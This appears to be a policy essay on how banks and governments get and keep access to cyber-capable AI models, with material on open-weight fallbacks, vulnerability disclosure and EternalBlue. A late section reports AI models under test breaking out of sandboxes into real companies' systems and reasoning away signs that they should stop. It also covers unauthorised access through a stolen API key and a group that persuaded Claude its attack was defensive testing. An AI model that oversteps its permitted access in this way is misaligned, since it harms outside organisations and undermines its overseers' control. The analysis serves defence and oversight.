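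Open-weight models are probably the best protection against losing permission to use a model. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, argues that the June ban encouraged European and Asian customers to look for them because no country can suddenly ban their use. That slightly overstates the protection, since a government can close the websites or cloud services that offer them, and Washington was reportedly considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models in July. A bank is safer if it has already stored a lawful copy and has the hardware to run it.

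The hardware needed to run open-weight models can be expensive. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised AI processors linked together. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a country would need to spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars on computing capacity for government and essential services. A savings bank would have to share such a system or use a smaller model. Open-weight models are also some months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks. Even so, this kind of fallback has already helped in a real emergency, when the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July used a Chinese model to investigate.

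If twenty banks run the same open-weight model on their own machines, their outages become mostly independent, but the model will still miss the same kinds of threats at every bank.

### Contracts and rules

A contract can require a supplier to give notice before it retires a model, help a customer move elsewhere and report a security breach, but it can't let the supplier ignore its own government. Anthropic had only hours to act in June, so a promise of 90 days' notice would not have helped, though a customer might have negotiated a refund.

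The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) also makes banks plan for the loss of technology suppliers that support their important functions. European authorities can supervise suppliers they designate as critical. They first designated suppliers in November 2025, naming nineteen companies, including the large American cloud providers but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI. According to Raconteur, Britain's regime for critical suppliers gives regulators direct oversight of companies whose failure could affect several financial institutions.

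Rules like these can reduce outages and reveal when many banks depend on the same company. They can do little about an order from Washington, so Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate with one another for published criteria, advance consultation and exceptions for allies. In May, when British banks still had no agreed access to Mythos, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey said the spillovers from cyber risk were too large for "a single sort of national approach", according to Kutler and Weldon.

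Until such agreements exist, banks have to assume that they could lose a model at short notice. Raconteur advises them to test what happens when an important one "goes dark". A bank could do this by switching off its model for a working day, with extra analysts ready, and counting the alerts that nobody reached. If there were 900, the bank probably relies on the model for more of its daily defence than its staff could take over in an emergency.

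## Whether access stays with defenders and serves defence

A supplier can also endanger its customers without an outage, by letting the wrong people use its model. Criminals might steal an approved user's login. A government agency might find flaws and save them for its own attacks. Or a model might break into systems that its user didn't intend it to access. Wider access makes each of these more likely, because it adds accounts, agencies and models that run with fewer safeguards.

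### Unauthorised use of Mythos

SiliconANGLE (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, described a small group in a private online forum that gained unauthorised access to Mythos on 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it. The group used the model regularly afterwards, though not for cybersecurity. Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration. According to Fortune (2026), one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group guessed where to find the model using information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training company.

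Anthropic's August risk report probably describes the same case. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that an outsider tipped Anthropic off in April. The company found that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to get an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. The route stayed open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them, which fits the time between the launch and Bloomberg's story on 21 April. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took customer data or a copy of the model.

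The contractors got in through Anthropic's own suppliers, so limiting Glasswing to fewer organisations would not have stopped them. They seem to have done no harm. But Anthropic had restricted this model because it was dangerous, and it still needed an outsider to point out the intruders. A foreign intelligence service would not have given a journalist a demonstration, as the contractors did, and might have gone unnoticed.

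More members do mean more accounts to steal. In an invented example, each approved account has a 0.1% chance of theft in a year.

| Approved accounts | Chance of at least one theft | Average thefts a year | Time to cut off each thief | Thieves' total access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% | 1 | 14 days | 14 days |
| 4,000 | 98% | 4 | 14 days | 56 days |
| 4,000 | 98% | 4 | 1 day | 4 days |

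Even the small programme will probably have an account stolen within a year or so. The large one gives thieves less time if its owner notices them quickly, so speed of detection can matter more than the number of members. Even one day of access is useful to a thief, because GPT‑6.2 Astra needed a median of 15.4 hours to take over AISI's hardest range, and the thief keeps any flaws found before the login stops working.

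OpenAI's scheme has the most accounts to protect. In April the company planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams, Axios reported. It has since limited the growth in accounts somewhat by working through partners, because a security firm can use the model on behalf of a hundred banks without each bank needing its own logins.

### What happened to Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a commercial program that security testers use to imitate an intruder with a foothold in a network, shows how a tool meant for defenders can reach criminals. Its owner, now the American company Fortra, vets buyers, but criminals have used it anyway, mostly by sharing pirated copies of older versions. By 2023 Microsoft had linked the ransomware families that relied on such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries.

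In 2023 an American court allowed Fortra, Microsoft and a health-sector security group to disrupt servers that criminals were using to run unlicensed copies of the program. In June 2024 a police operation led by Britain's National Crime Agency identified 690 internet addresses that hosted unlicensed copies, and service providers shut down 593 of them within the week. Fortra said in March 2025 that the number of unauthorised copies it could see had fallen by 80% in two years.

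That was a success, but it came more than a decade after the program went on sale, and the figure counts copies, not attacks. Some criminals had moved to similar tools, such as Sliver, which is free, and pirated copies of Brute Ratel, another commercial product.

Mythos is easier to protect than Cobalt Strike in one important way, because it runs on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners control. Anthropic can therefore cancel a stolen key, as it did in April. Anyone with a copy of Cobalt Strike can run it, and Fortra can't switch it off. Vetting buyers failed for Cobalt Strike mainly because they received something that others could copy.

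The benefits and risks of wider access are much more closely matched if someone steals the model's weights. Giving another bank access adds little to the risk of theft as long as the bank never holds the weights. Running the model on a government's own classified network would add more, because it would require installing a copy of the weights there.

### Flaws that governments keep

An agency that finds a flaw can report it to the software's maker or keep it for spying. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a flaw in Windows file sharing secret and built an exploit for it called EternalBlue. Former officials told the Washington Post in 2017 that the agency had used the exploit for more than five years and collected an extraordinary amount of intelligence with it.

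The NSA then lost control of EternalBlue to a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers, and nobody has publicly established how. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017. The group published the exploit a month later. On 12 May a self-spreading program called WannaCry used it to lock more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and demand payment. WannaCry disrupted about a third of the National Health Service trusts in England, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

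Most victims could have installed Microsoft's patch, so slow patching was partly to blame. But they had 59 days to install it, when they might have had five years. If half of the remaining unpatched computers install a patch every twelve months, as assumed in the earlier calculation of the defenders' lead, about 11% are protected after two months and about 97% after five years.

The United States decides which flaws to keep through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The process dates from 2010, but the White House published its full rules only in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. It works roughly like this:

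1. An agency that finds a flaw unknown to the public submits it, with a recommendation to disclose or keep it, to a secretariat that the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies have five business days to agree or object. If they object, they try to settle the matter with the agency that found the flaw.
3. If they fail, a review board looks for a consensus and otherwise votes. The Treasury, Commerce and Homeland Security departments sit on it alongside the NSA and the CIA.
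4. If the decision is to disclose, the government tells the software's maker, within seven business days if possible. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year.

The agencies weigh how widely people use the software, how likely others are to find the flaw, what intelligence it could yield, and what disclosure or secrecy would do to American companies and allies. An agency can sometimes avoid the process. In 2016 the FBI paid an outside party to open a dead gunman's iPhone but didn't buy the technical details of the method, so it said it had nothing to submit. An agency that buys only the results from a contractor with a cyber-capable model could also lack the details to submit.

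Outsiders can't easily judge how well the process works. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it didn't say how long it had used them first. According to the first public report on the wider process, the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 financial year, but the report doesn't include how many the government kept secret.

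### Secrecy or disclosure

In 2014, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, argued for keeping some flaws secret. Disclosing a flaw can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack or expose a foreign hacking operation. Other countries are unlikely to disclose theirs in return. A patch also puts those who don't install it at risk. But Daniel did not want a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws, because it would leave Americans exposed too.

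The argument for disclosing vulnerabilities starts from the fact that governments and their targets use the same software. The NSA could not leave a foreign ministry's copy of Windows open to attack without leaving American hospitals' copies open as well. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, compared the loss of the NSA's EternalBlue exploit to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the American military. Although a patch can make a stolen exploit harmless, the comparison slightly understates the problem because a thief can give every criminal a copy of the exploit.

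Whether an agency should keep a flaw secret depends largely on how often others find the same flaw. RAND estimated from its collection of exploits that others find 5.7% of flaws a year, so an agency that kept 100 flaws for a year would expect others to find about six. At the upper estimate of Herr, Schneier and Morris, they would find 20. If rival governments ran similar models over the same software and found half of the flaws, secrecy would leave the agency's own country exposed to about 50 flaws that its rivals also know. The flaws would also be less useful for spying, because software makers using such models would find and fix more of them. Cyber-capable models therefore probably strengthen the case for disclosure, at least for popular software, but less so for obscure equipment that only a foreign army uses.

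Models could also give the review board far more work than it can handle. This autumn, Anthropic's models were finding more than 5,000 candidate flaws a month in open-source code alone. Even if only 1% of that number reached the board, it would have 50 cases at each monthly meeting, more than the government disclosed in the whole 2023 financial year. A rule that agencies must disclose a flaw unless the board votes within a month to keep it secret would make delay favour the public. Without such a rule, an agency can keep a flaw secret simply because the board has not discussed it.

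### What the NSA does with Mythos

There is good evidence that the American government has used Mythos for defence. *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports a US official's account that the model found vulnerabilities in classified government systems. The government was testing its own systems, with staff playing the attackers. Supporters of wider access have this kind of work in mind.

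There is much less evidence that the models are used for attack. In June the Financial Times, citing anonymous sources, reported that Anthropic had sent about half a dozen engineers to the NSA to help it use Mythos for certain applications. *АНБ готує Anthropic Mythos для використання в кіберопераціях* (Сизов, 2026) repeats this report and adds that it is unclear whether the agency actively uses either the engineers or the model in hacking operations. Ferreira (2026) has a stronger headline, *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims*. Both articles mention the half-dozen engineers, so they probably rely on the same report and shouldn't count as separate evidence.

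The NSA's job includes attacking foreign networks as well as protecting American ones. It has Mythos, a model that is good at both, and engineers to help it. Someone there has probably tried Mythos on a foreign target, but that is an inference from the agency's purpose. Nothing public shows which flaws the NSA has found with the model, whether it has submitted any for review, or whether it has used one against anybody.

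The inference alone is enough to cause trouble for other governments. A European finance ministry that asks Washington to give its banks Mythos is asking for a tool that the NSA may be using against European systems. If the banks find and report flaws that the NSA relies on, the agency loses the access those flaws gave it. American officials could consider that when deciding who gets the model, though there is no sign that it influenced the June restrictions.

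### Models that left their tests

In July and August, three developers disclosed that models being tested had reached other companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing.

| Disclosed | Model's developer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI | Several models got out of a closed test and into Hugging Face's systems |
| 30 July | Anthropic | Three models entered the systems of three organisations |
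| 4 August | Anthropic | Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during AISI's tests |
| Early August | Meta | Meta said its AI had hacked another company |
| 9 September | Anthropic | Anthropic added a fourth case, from January |

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the fullest account. After OpenAI's announcement, the company searched 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation. Each test asked the model to break into a fictional company and told it that it had no internet access, but the model did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests. In the most serious case, the model reached a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data.

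Neither Anthropic nor the two organisations it initially managed to contact had noticed anything. A follow-up letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained that the earliest case, from April, went undetected for about three months and that Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an even earlier case, from January, that the company's first search had missed and that went unnoticed for about seven months. The company then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

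Nolan (2026) reports that both companies paused some training as a result, OpenAI for two weeks and Anthropic for several. Anthropic also stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models until it had new rules for them.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to some press coverage that said OpenAI's models had "gone rogue", because this shifts responsibility from the people who removed the safeguards and failed to seal the test. The models had instructions to find a way through a computer system, and they did so. In July, Anthropic similarly described its own cases as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model.

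By the end of August, Anthropic had partly changed its mind. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still blames poor containment, but also identifies two faults in the models: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that would require it to stop, and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. So Woodward and Rogoyski are right that people left the models poorly contained, but a better-behaved model would not have exploited that, or would at least have stopped sooner.

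The three models in the July disclosure behaved differently after encountering signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, continued. Mythos 5 initially inferred that its targets might be real, but then reasoned that they were not. A newer research model stopped. Anthropic is rightly cautious about calling this a trend, since it has only three cases and the tests differed.

### How far a test resembles a bank

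*American Banker* headlined its article on the disclosures *Anthropic's model breakout another wake-up call for banks* (Crosman, 2026). The law firm Lowenstein Sandler was more careful, writing that two laboratories' disclosures in nine days didn't establish an industry pattern but did show that the risk was no longer hypothetical. Meta's announcement and AISI's report followed within days and make a pattern more plausible.

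A bank would use a model under better conditions, in some respects, than those in Anthropic's tests, which gave the models a false description of their surroundings and no limits on where to search. The bank's staff can truthfully tell the model that the systems are real and list the ones it may touch. Most of what a bank would use a model for, such as scanning its own source code, also gives the model little reason to look for other machines.

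A bank is riskier in other respects. Its network connects to payment systems, suppliers and customers, so a model can stray into someone else's computer even if everything is set up correctly. Anthropic found that models are more likely to stray when they can't complete the task, which can easily happen at a bank because real servers are often offline. Glasswing partners also use Mythos 5 without cyber safeguards, as the testers did. According to Anthropic, the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what the models did in the tests. A bank that moves from Fable 5 to Mythos 5 loses that protection as well as the refusals.

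Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this isn't a reliable estimate of a bank's own accident rate. Many of those runs may have had no working internet connection, in which case the rate among connected runs would be higher. A bank's rate would probably be lower than in the tests if it only used a model to scan code, and could be higher if it let a model attack its live network overnight with nobody watching.

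### Safeguards on approved users

Requiring customers to prove which company they are makes it harder for attackers to pose as defenders, a deception that a model can't reliably detect. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the group behind the 2025 spying campaign persuaded Claude that the work was defensive testing. Identity checks do less to stop insiders. The Next Web reports that Anthropic conceded in its risk report that, before April, someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job at one of its vendors.

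Stronger logins help protect accounts from thieves. OpenAI makes individual Daybreak members use a physical security key, but under its earlier rules for GPT‑5.5 it let organisations simply attest that their own login systems resisted phishing. That may be reasonable for a large bank supervised by regulators, but it is a weaker assurance from a small contractor.

Monitoring has a mixed record. In a September report on misuse, Anthropic (2026) said it had found no malicious activity on Fable or Mythos. All the cases it described, from December 2025 to August 2026, involved its less capable models. This is encouraging, but Anthropic can count only the misuse it notices. The Next Web also reports that a wrong setting stopped Anthropic's biological-weapons filters from blocking or recording anything for eleven months on the platforms where contractors rate its models. About 50,000 people had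 access, and a later search found no clearly concerning misuse. A similar mistake could disable a cyber monitor just as easily.

Banks may not want their supplier to keep the records that close monitoring produces. Anthropic has tried to meet this objection with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes as a system that looks for misuse automatically without retaining the customer's data. But if the automatic check missed something, investigators would have fewer records to examine, and both of Anthropic's searches for stray models depended on old records.

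Limits on scope are the main defence against a model acting outside its permitted area. Anthropic now asks outside testers to seal the test environment, confirm that the task is possible, and phrase limits as instructions, because "you should not access the internet" still applies if someone has misconfigured the network, while "you have no internet access" becomes false. A separate monitor should end any run that leaves its permitted area. In August, Anthropic was still writing equivalent rules for Glasswing partners, who had been using Mythos models for nearly five months.

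The American and British AI institutes have tried to defeat Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic says their work improved its systems. The evaluation group METR has published an independent review of OpenAI's July incident, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. Neither exercise shows whether a fake company could get into Daybreak or Glasswing, or how long a thief could use a bank's AI account before anyone noticed. Nobody seems to have published an independent test of either, although a security firm could run one in a few weeks with an invented company and a volunteer bank.

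Requiring users to disclose the flaws they find would deal with hoarding. The Daybreak controls listed in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Launches GPT-5.6-Cyber for Advanced Defensive Security Testing* include no duty to report flaws in other companies' software, though individual contracts may contain one. Developers could add this duty, with exceptions for a bank's own private systems. Most banks would have little reason to refuse, but an intelligence agency would have a strong one, and even if it agreed, the developer probably couldn't check which flaws it had kept secret.
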